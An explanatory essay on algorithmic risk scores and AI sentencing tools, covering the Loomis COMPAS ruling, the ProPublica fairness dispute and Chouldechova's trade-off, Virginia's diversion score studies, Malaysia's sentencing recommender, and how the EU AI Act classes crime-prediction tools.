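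Two rows of the table are hard to distinguish. A judge may use the score to help decide whether someone can live safely in the community, but not to decide whether to send them to prison. When the choice is between prison and probation, deciding that someone can't live safely in the community amounts to deciding on prison. Loomis's judge cited the score in ruling out probation, and the higher court found nothing wrong, because the judge had other reasons and later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. A judge who lists other reasons is therefore unlikely to break the rule, and there are nearly always other reasons in a serious case.

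The court also tried to let scores help defendants without hurting them. That is difficult when the choice is between prison and probation. If one offender avoids prison because of a low score, a similar offender with a high score goes to prison because their score wasn't low.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with everything else, but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court can hardly tell from a transcript which of the two a judge did. Abrahamson made the more practical suggestion that judges be required to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which takes time but gives the appeal court some reasoning to examine.

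State legislatures had mostly encouraged risk scores by then. Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider them, and Oklahoma required an assessment to determine who was eligible for community punishment. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### Whether written warnings change a sentence

The Wisconsin court requires every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment to list the limits on its use. The report should also warn the judge that:

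- the maker has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and its users must keep checking it as populations change;
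- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Loomis's case gives some reason to doubt that such warnings work. His report already included an instruction that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the score in choosing the sentence, and the judge cited it. The higher court treated the instruction as evidence that the judge knew the scores' limits.

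The judge may have given the score little weight, as the higher court concluded. But the judge gave the assurance after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are bad at judging what they would have decided without seeing a number. Automation bias is also a problem, because a judge inclined to follow the score may do so despite one more reason to doubt it.

The warnings are also hard to act on. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders doesn't learn whether to treat a Black defendant's score of 8 as an 8, a 7 or a 5. It also isn't clear that a judge may adjust a score based on the defendant's race. Knowing how many of every 100 Wisconsin offenders with that score reoffended would be more useful. The court said the warnings should change as new data arrive, so a local study could supply that figure.

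No published experiment seems to have tested how the Wisconsin warnings affect judges, although records from Virginia give some idea of how judges respond to scores. For now the warnings probably matter most to defence lawyers, who can quote them when arguing that a judge should give a score less weight.

### ProPublica's figures and the maker's reply

The warning about minority offenders came partly from an investigation that ProPublica published less than two months before the ruling. Its reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched the scores with later criminal records. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and they treated medium and high scores as "higher risk". The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants, including the following two groups.

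| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that the tool was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labeled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have been labeled low risk. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the table does not show how the tool's errors affected sentences.

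Northpointe replied with the kind of comparison in the last row. If about 60% of people labeled higher-risk reoffend whatever their race, the label means much the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own numbers roughly fit this pattern. Some critics also argued that ProPublica had set the threshold for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap in errors remained at a much higher threshold.

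*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had built its data set in a way that exaggerated the share of people who reoffended. Correcting the mistake lowered that share from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake also distorted the figures in the last row of the table, but it had little effect on the rows that ProPublica's accusation depended on.

### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe looked at how many of the people the tool labelled higher risk went on to reoffend, which is what a judge reading a score wants to know. ProPublica looked at how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk. That Matters more to a defendant who won't reoffend and doesn't want to go to prison because of a wrong prediction.

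It would be natural to demand a tool that is equal on both measures. Chouldechova showed that this is usually impossible if the two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who don't reoffend whom the tool labelled high risk.
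- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the tool labelled low risk.

Take a group of *N* people. Of these, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. These correct labels make up a share PPV of all the high-risk labels, so the number of wrong ones is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

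FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) for two groups, but the groups reoffend at different rates (*p*), its false positive rate (FPR) must also differ between them. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35 for two groups of 1,200 people each, and that 50% of group A and 40% of group B reoffend.

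| | Group A (*p* = 0.5) | Group B (*p* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffend and have a high-risk label | 390 | 312 |
| Don't reoffend but have a high-risk label | 260 | 208 |
| Don't reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 260/600, about 43% | 208/720, about 29% |

In each group, 60% of people labeled high-risk reoffend, and the tool misses an equal share of reoffenders. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are 1.5 times as likely as those in group B to be labeled high-risk.

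The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate, or if every high-risk label is correct, since PPV is then 1 and there are no false positives. Otherwise, at least one of the measures must differ between the groups. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate of Broward's Black defendants to match that of white defendants, with PPV equal in both groups, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. A score of 6 would then count as high risk for one defendant but not for another solely because of race, and American courts would probably reject that.

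### What this means for banning scores

Chouldechova's formula holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk, including a judge's intuition. This weakens one common argument for a ban, that unequal false positive rates are a defect of the software and would disappear with it. Judges whose high-risk judgments were equally reliable for both groups would face the same conflict, and their errors would be harder to measure without recorded scores.

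But the formula doesn't show that COMPAS was fair, or that the whole gap in false positive rates in Broward County was unavoidable. The tool also missed white reoffenders much more often than Black ones, which widened the gap. If its false negative rate had been about 37% for both groups, with the other figures unchanged, the false positive rates would have been about 39% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, a gap of 11 points instead of 21. The formula doesn't rule this out, though achieving it might take a better tool or separate cut-offs.

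The base rates are also uncertain because ProPublica counted arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have offended without being caught. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and equal PPV no longer means that the label is equally accurate for both groups.

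The harm a false positive does depends on how the court uses the score. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives the maximum sentence to everyone labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who won't reoffend, the gap between two groups' average sentences would then equal the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. With sentences of 12 and 36 months and false positive rates of 43% and 29%, people in group A who won't reoffend would serve about 3.4 months more on average than those in the other group. If the label led only to an offer of drug treatment, the same errors would do far less harm.

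This supports the kind of line the Wisconsin court drew between using scores to set the severity of a sentence and using them to plan supervision, provided that judges keep to it. It doesn't support banning scores for every purpose, and Chouldechova wants to improve them rather than abandon them. The case for a complete ban has to rest on another ground, such as the principle that nobody should spend longer in prison because of what similar people did. Like the dignity argument against autonomous weapons, that objection would apply even to an accurate tool.

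### COMPAS against untrained people

In 2018, the researchers Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested the usual argument for allowing scores, that they predict better than people do, with 400 people recruited online. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from a public COMPAS data set and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

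Neither figure is impressive. If 36.2% of defendants reoffend, as the corrected Broward figures suggest, someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right almost 64% of the time. That prediction would be useless to a judge, though, because it doesn't separate riskier defendants from safer ones. COMPAS did separate them to some extent, since ProPublica found that people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low ones.

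The experiment doesn't show that judges predict as well as COMPAS. The participants saw a few selected facts, while a judge reads a thick file and watches the defendant in court, and the extra information may help or distract. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to beat professional judgment. Part of the tools' advantage may come from concentrating on a few relevant facts, as Dressel and Farid's participants had to.

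Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a later review of research on predicting reoffending, found that simple statistical models performed about as well as complex ones. If a simple public formula predicts about as well as a secret one, a state loses little accuracy by barring courts from using secret ones. These studies don't show how well a current AI model would do with a complete case file. Such a model might predict better, but a defendant would find it even harder to challenge.

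### Later rulings in Canada and Arizona

Two years after the Wisconsin decision, the Supreme Court of Canada dealt more firmly with unvalidated tools in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case about prison decisions rather than sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected to five tests that the federal prison service used to estimate his risk of reoffending and potential for violence. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and temporary releases.

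Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The court held that the service had breached this duty because nobody had shown the tests were accurate for Indigenous offenders. According to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), the vote was seven to two, and the service effectively had to check the tests for cultural bias or stop using them.

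Wisconsin's judges also had a tool that nobody had validated for the people it was used on, but they let courts keep using it with a warning. The Canadian court made the agency that wanted the tool responsible for checking it. This is a restriction, but it becomes a ban on any tool that fails the check or never gets one. It also requires more of the agency, which can commission a study, than of a prisoner, who can't. Its weakness is enforcement, as Ewert's litigation took 18 years, according to Matychuk's title. The EU's AI Act is meant to avoid such delays by imposing duties before anyone uses a high-risk tool.

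On 30 September 2026, an Arizona appeal court considered a use of AI in sentencing that involved no risk score, in *State v. Horcasitas*. A jury had convicted a man of manslaughter for fatally shooting a driver, Christopher Pelkey, in a confrontation at a traffic light. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey forgave the killer, in words his sister had imagined. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* describes the video as probably the first of its kind in an American court.

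*AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that the trial judge praised an AI video of the victim, Pelkey, called it genuine and treated the forgiveness in it as coming from his heart, then imposed ten and a half years. The appeal court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. It allowed the real recordings of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part too unreliable because it presented his sister's words as his. The court held that the family's disclosure that AI made the video did not solve this problem.

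There is a better case for using a risk score in court than an invented statement, because the score summarises what happened to real offenders. But the two courts also treated the judge's reasoning differently. In Wisconsin, the judge's assurance that the score had made no difference was one reason the court upheld the sentence. The Arizona court found the hearing unfair because the judge had relied on unreliable material, even though it couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Under that approach, a defendant who showed that a judge had relied on an unreliable score would not also have to prove how many months it added.

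## Sentencing tools in Virginia and Malaysia

Virginia's legislature set a goal for its risk score before anyone had built one, whereas Wisconsin's highest court attached warnings to a secret score that judges were already using. In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, so it needed more prison beds. To free some, lawmakers wanted to divert a quarter of the drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail to alternatives such as probation. The Code of Virginia (*§ 17.1-803*) requires the state's Sentencing Commission to build a tool from a study of Virginia felons and see whether it can meet that goal.

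The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a much more open-ended tool in 2020. It recommends the sentence itself, based on what judges gave in earlier cases.

### How Virginia's score enters the guidelines

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2008) reports studying 1,500 drug and property felons to find which factors were associated with reoffending. It tested a first version of the resulting risk assessment tool in six court circuits and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, list the revised version's factors: the type of offence, any additional offences, age, gender, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, previous felony convictions and previous incarceration. Each answer adds a fixed number of points, and the total is meant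 to predict whether the person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community.

After a conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in worksheets that produce a recommended sentencing range. Judges can go outside the range if they explain why in writing. The risk score is an extra worksheet used only for drug, theft and fraud offenders whose range already calls for jail or prison. It excludes people with a past or present violent conviction, those who sold an ounce or more of cocaine, and those who face a mandatory minimum term.

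If the score falls below a cutoff, the officer ticks a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the range on the cover sheet. Suppose the range for a woman convicted of theft is centred on 18 months in prison. Once the box is ticked, the judge can give her probation, a few months in jail or the full 18 months, and any of these complies with the guidelines. On paper, the score can only lower a sentence, and a judge who ignores the recommendation doesn't have to explain why.

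According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), officers scored 4,225 people in the 2025 fiscal year. The tool recommended an alternative sentence for 49% of them, and judges gave one to 49.3% of those. About a third of the alternatives were jail terms of under a year instead of prison.

### What changed after 2002

Stevenson and Doleac obtained the Commission's sentencing records and matched them with court records to add race, gender and later charges. They first compared people who scored just above the cutoff with those just below it. A difference of a point or two is a very weak indicator of how dangerous someone is, and the two groups had similar ages, records and recommended sentences. Those just above the cutoff were still 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The tick clearly affected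 sentences, though not always through the judge, since most convictions come from guilty pleas and prosecutors can see the score while they bargain.

That comparison doesn't show whether the policy reduced imprisonment overall. To find out, the researchers looked at sentences in the two years before and after July 2002 and used defendants who didn't qualify for a score as a control group. If sentences had fallen by 5% in both groups, something other than the score would probably explain the fall.

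By this measure, the score did not change the share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison, or their average sentence, but it did change who got the long sentences. Stevenson and Doleac estimated scores from facts such as age, offence and record, because their study left out the six circuits that had tried the first version and the others had no scores from before July 2002. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest estimated scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a bad sign, although the rules gave it no meaning.

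The study found no robust evidence that crime fell, although moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should at least have reduced it. Its main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. A similar estimate in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published version is 0.8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

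One reason is that the score predicts poorly. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the score would rank the reoffender higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, including race, and it reached only 59%. The defendants are fairly alike, which makes them hard to rank, and a more elaborate tool would evidently not have helped much.

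A study by Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University looks more favourable. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, it covered more than 50,000 Virginia convictions and found that a recommendation kept more low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The likelihood of staying out rose by 16% for drug offenders, 11% for fraud offenders and 6% for theft offenders. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's result, because people who get the recommendation can gain while those who don't get it lose.

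Ho also concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending, because 14% of low-risk people whom judges diverted reoffended, compared with 25.7% of those whom judges locked up anyway. But judges may have locked up some people because of worrying signs that the worksheet doesn't cover. The comparison at the cutoff largely avoids this problem, and its result was the opposite. People just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. There was no clear difference in convictions, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

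### Young defendants and Black defendants

Judges followed only 44% of the tool's recommendations for diversion in the period that Stevenson and Doleac studied most closely. A lack of places in alternative programs may explain some of this, since other research they cite suggests that judges divert more people in counties that offer alternatives such as mental health treatment. But judges' decisions also varied with age, as defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

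The tool adds 13 points to the score for being under 30, but only nine for five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison. This is reasonable as a forecast, because young people reoffend more. But judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people because judges consider them less to blame. So a judge who diverts a 19-year-old with a high score has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

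Even with this leniency, adopting the score made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones, and lengthened their sentences by about 12%. If judges had always followed the tool, the increase in the likelihood of jail or prison would have been about 15 percentage points. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that always following the tool would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young people. A legislature that wanted to reduce imprisonment might accept that tradeoff, but it should know about it beforehand.

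Race is not one of the factors, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence to count as low risk, mainly because of differences in earlier imprisonment, employment, gender and marital status. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score had widened the racial gap in sentences, though they couldn't rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in sentence length for Black defendants. Among the half of judges who responded most to the tick, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. The researchers call this result a red flag but don't generalise from it, because these judges were a selected group.

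Judges could depart from the scores, and in both studies this discretion disadvantaged Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similarly high scores. Ho found that judges rejected the tool's lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black.

### A Malaysian system that learns from past sentences

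Magistrates in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used their system in February 2020. It initially covered two offences, drug possession and rape (The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020)). GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* reports that the courts chose these offences because they had a lot of data on them.

Sarawak Information Systems built the software from cases that the two states' courts had registered between 2014 and 2019. For drug possession, the inputs include the age of the accused and the type and weight of the drug, according to Disruptive Tech Asia. The court enters facts like these, and within minutes the software recommends a sentence based on comparable cases. The states' chief judge wanted to stop one magistrate from imposing a fine where another would impose two years, and promised that the system would "lead to consistency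 of sentencing" (SoyaCincau (2020)).

Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer whose client was sentenced with the system's help, told reporters that the recommendation was too harsh for a minor drug charge. MalaysiaNow (2022) reports that he also complained that nobody had properly consulted lawyers or the public, and called the practice unconstitutional because the Criminal Procedure Code doesn't provide for it. The Code's silence may not settle the matter, since judges have always looked at earlier sentences. But when a judge cites an earlier case, the defence can argue that it was different, which it can't do with a recommendation unless it knows which cases the software drew on.

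Malaysia's government told the UN human rights office that the system is only a "non-binding guideline for judges". Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) describes three cases that show how judges have used their discretion.

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months, to deter others | High Court shortened it without explanation |
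| *Adrian Kheung Peng Yin* (2021) | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | None reported |
| *Sukerdi bin Damit* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld it |

The system recommended ten months for both drug offenders, although one had seven times as much methamphetamine as the other. The reported facts don't explain this, though the offenders' records or other circumstances may. In *Sukerdi*, the defence argued that the recommended term was excessive. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. Loomis lost in Wisconsin for much the same reason.

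The system has spread since 2020. In July 2021 the federal judiciary announced that it would introduce a version in the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia in phases. Judges there enter the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the amount of any drugs. The recommended range is still based on sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. Federal authorities aimed to finish a nationwide trial in April 2022, though it was not entirely clear how courts would use the tools, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022).

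As of July 2026, courts in several states were using such tools, and Malaysia had no rules on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for judges. The government was consulting on a general AI bill, but its published plans did not mention criminal procedure. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes a research project on the tools.

Other courts also insist that such software only advises. China's Supreme People's Court told judges in December 2022 to treat AI output as a reference and to make the decision themselves. Courts in the United States mostly use risk scores, not recommended sentences. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix lists 27 states that use the scores at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits them.

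### Automation bias among judges

Judges in both places often depart from the software's recommendations, so automation bias might seem a minor worry. SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) reports a Khazanah Research Institute analysis that found judges in Malaysia's pilot followed the recommendation in a third of cases. One Virginia judge said of the risk score, "I also don't go to psychics." Virginia's judges also used the tool less over time, diverting 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% by 2017, though the 2025 figure is back near the earlier level.

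Judges' departures from a tool's recommendations don't prove that their other decisions were independent, however. In Virginia, a tick that reflected a difference in risk of only a point or two changed sentences by about a quarter. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar effect among bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. They also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

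Albright's explanation is that judges risk less from a mistake when a tool recommended the decision. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point out that the tool had advised release. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac the same thing. It may also explain why sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average after Virginia courts adopted a separate tool for sex offenders, even though that tool can only raise the top of the recommended range. Judges may have felt safer being lenient to someone with a low score.

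Judges who want to protect themselves by following a tool's recommendation aren't misled by it, so more warnings about the tool's accuracy would do little. Requiring judges to give their own reasons for following the recommendation might do more, because they could no longer leave the explanation to the tool.

### Why open-endedness is a problem

A system that learns from past sentences treats them as correct. Suppose magistrates used to give 10 months for a certain drug offence, and today's magistrates would give 6 without the system's advice. If they follow the system in a share *f* of cases, the average sentence is 10*f* + 6(1 − *f*) months. That is about 7.3 months if they follow it in a third of cases, and 9.6 if they follow it in 90%.

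If the developer then retrains the system on the new sentences, that average becomes the next recommendation. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the recommendation and the magistrates' own view by *f*. After three rounds, the system would recommend about 6.1 months in the first case and 8.9 in the second. So the more consistent the system makes judges, the longer it preserves old sentences, including any that were too harsh. Without retraining, the recommendation stays at 10 months. In 2022 it was not publicly known whether Sarawak Information Systems had added any cases after 2019.

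The company removed race from the data to prevent bias. Virginia's experience suggests that this has limited value, because its tool never used race and Black defendants still received higher risk scores. The Peninsular version uses nationality and occupation, which could produce similar differences. A legislature should decide whether foreigners get different sentences for the same offence, but a developer can decide this by accident when choosing which data to include.

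A related problem is that the outcome a tool predicts can differ from the one the law specifies. Virginia's statute is about how likely a felon is to become "a threat to public safety", but the tool predicts any felony conviction, so a new drug conviction counts as much as a robbery. A tool that predicts arrests is even further from the legal question. Neither outcome bears on how much blame an offender deserves, which is why judges' assessments of young offenders differ from the Virginia score.

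Tools also spread beyond their original use. COMPAS moved from planning treatment to sentencing. Malaysia's system grew from two offences to others, and from two states to courts whose judges had passed none of the sentences it was trained on. In Virginia, the legislature asked for the sex-offender tool in 1999, while the diversion tool was still on trial. The diversion tool was supposed to keep low-risk people out of prison, while the sex-offender tool allows judges to keep high-risk people in longer. A high enough score on the sex-offender tool raises the top of the sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Judges rarely give sentences in the extended part of the range. In the 2025 fiscal year, none of the 61 people whom the tool put in a higher-risk group under the rape guidelines got one.

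Drift can also favour defendants. The Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2004) directed the Commission to consider recommending more low-risk people for alternatives, and the Commission raised the cutoff that July. This was still a policy change, but elected lawmakers asked for it in a public document.

### Six limits and the evidence for them

Each of these dangers suggests a limit that a legislature could write into law. Virginia has tried several of them.

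| Danger | Limit | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts such as nationality or employment affect sentences without a public decision | A fixed, published list of inputs | Yes, in Virginia |
| The tool spreads to new offences or decisions | One purpose, fixed by statute | Partly, in Virginia |
| High scores lengthen sentences | Use only to lower a sentence | Yes, and it failed for the highest scorers |
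| The predicted outcome is a poor substitute for the legal question | Published validation on local offenders | Virginia has done this, but its effect on sentences is unknown |
| Judges follow the tool for cover, or ignore it for bad reasons | Written reasons for following as well as for departing | No |
| Old sentences or old data remain the standard | An expiry date | No |

Because Virginia's tool used a fixed set of inputs, the choice of inputs was easy to criticise and change. In 2013 the Commission dropped employment and marital status, which have no bearing on guilt and had contributed to the racial gap in scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this affected imprisonment, reoffending or racial disparities. The change therefore seems to have done no harm, but it is not evidence that removing a questionable factor makes sentences fairer.

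The rule that a score may only lower a sentence looks like the best protection for defendants, so its failure matters most. The law can forbid a judge from citing a high score but can't easily stop the judge from noticing it. Showing the court the tick but not the number wouldn't help much, because a judge who knows that everyone eligible gets a score will infer from a missing tick that the score was high. A more promising variant, which nobody appears to have tried, would be to tell judges the average sentence that similar offenders received before the tool existed and require a reason for exceeding it when there is no tick.

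In Virginia, a validation study from 2010 to 2012 found that two separate tools, one for drug offenders and one for theft and fraud, would predict better than a single one, and the Commission switched to them. The Malaysian system is harder to validate because it recommends a sentence instead of predicting an outcome that can later be observed. Researchers could at least check whether similar offenders now get more similar sentences, which was the system's purpose.

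Virginia requires reasons only from judges who sentence outside the guidelines. Ho suggests that judges should pause and reconsider when they depart from the tool's advice. A duty that applied only to departures would push judges to follow the tool, which in Virginia would have put more young people in prison. If judges also had to explain why they followed the tool, neither choice would be easier, and appeal courts would have something better to review than they had in *Sukerdi*. Giving these explanations would take time, which busy magistrates' courts lack and which the Malaysian system was partly meant to save.

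An expiry date would make the agency that runs a tool justify keeping it every few years. Virginia's first statewide version lasted more than a decade, although Stevenson and Doleac found that the jump in sentences at the cutoff shrank after the first two years and was often too small to distinguish from zero. With a five-year limit, the Commission would have had to examine this by 2007 and decide whether to keep the tool, fix it or let it lapse.

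## How the EU's AI Act divides prohibited from high-risk uses

The European Union has sorted uses of AI into categories in advance, whereas Virginia's lawmakers set limits on one sentencing tool at a time. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses and allows others, classed as "high-risk", only under conditions. Both categories include tools that predict crime.

Article 5 contains the bans. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and real-time face recognition by police in public places. Most forbid both selling and using such a system. They depend more on a system's purpose than on how it works, so software that unlocks a phone by recognising a face is legal.

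A use on both lists is banned, whatever safeguards the maker adds. The ban list is harder to change. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list unless Parliament or the member governments object, but a new ban needs a new law. The EU passed such a law in 2026, banning AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

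### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence if the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means any automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely behaviour. The characteristics listed as examples in the Act's preamble are nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

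The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to that crime. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, include an example in which police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they have discussed buying weapons in online chat groups. The police may use AI that combines crime patterns by area with records of where the suspects' cars have been. Without the chats, they could not use AI to pick out the same two people by their ages, addresses and cars.

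In the preamble, lawmakers based the ban on the presumption of innocence and said people should be judged on what they have actually done. This is an objection in principle, but lawmakers applied it only in part. The Act allows reoffending scores, which also involve judging people partly on what they have not yet done.

The Commission's examples of banned tools include one that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another rates children as likely offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score. A police force can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact to the profile, since the Commission says any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". Predictions about places are not banned unless the software uses an area's score to rate a person who lives there.

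### Duties for high-risk tools

For law enforcement, the high-risk list includes lie detectors, tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence, and tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling. For courts, it covers AI that helps a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI in courts include software that finds similar past cases and drafts a decision based on their outcomes. Malaysia's sentencing system would therefore probably count as high-risk, while software that only transcribes hearings would not.

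The main duties would apply to a reoffending tool as follows.

| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The maker identifies foreseeable harms, such as wrongly high scores, and works to reduce them for as long as the tool is in use |
| Data quality | The data represent the people and places the tool is meant for |
| Records | The tool logs its operation, and its users keep the logs for at least six months |
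| Human oversight | A trained person can understand, question and reject the score, and knows about automation bias |
| Impact assessment | Before first using the tool, a public body sets out whom it will affect, how it could harm their rights and what it will do if that happens |

The data requirement is meant to ensure that tools are validated on the local population, an issue raised in the Loomis and Ewert cases. A developer that had tested its tool only on Americans could not sell it to a court in Lisbon without further validation.

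The duties have gaps. None of them specifies what a judge may do with a score, so a tool could meet them all and still be open-ended. A national legislature would have to add a limit, such as a rule that a score may only shorten a sentence. In most cases the maker certifies its own compliance, without an outside inspector. The EU's register of high-risk systems lists police tools in a non-public section, so defence lawyers can't look them up.

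### One tool on both lists

Under the AI Act, software that estimates how likely a person is to commit a burglary in the next two years may be prohibited or high-risk, depending on how the police or courts use it.

| Version | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores every resident by age, address, debts and car | Banned | Nothing links the residents to a crime |
| Does the same, but an officer confirms each score | Probably still banned | The officer has no facts about a crime to assess |
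| Helps detectives assess a suspect whose fingerprints were at a break-in | High-risk | The detectives' assessment already rests on evidence |
| Scores convicted burglars before sentencing | High-risk | The conviction counts as a verifiable fact |
| Predicts which streets will have burglaries | On neither list | It does not assess a person |
| Checks a probation officer's risk form for missing answers | Exempt from the high-risk duties | It only prepares a human's assessment |

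The software moves from banned to restricted if it is used only on people whom verifiable facts already connect to a crime, and a human assesses those facts. Human review without such facts isn't enough. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that a human reviewer doesn't take a tool off the high-risk list either.

Whether a tool is prohibited depends less on its inputs than one might expect. The Commission's 2025 guidelines permit a tool that uses age group, social behaviour, income and employment to help a judge decide on detention before trial. COMPAS would also be high-risk rather than banned when a court uses it on a convicted offender.

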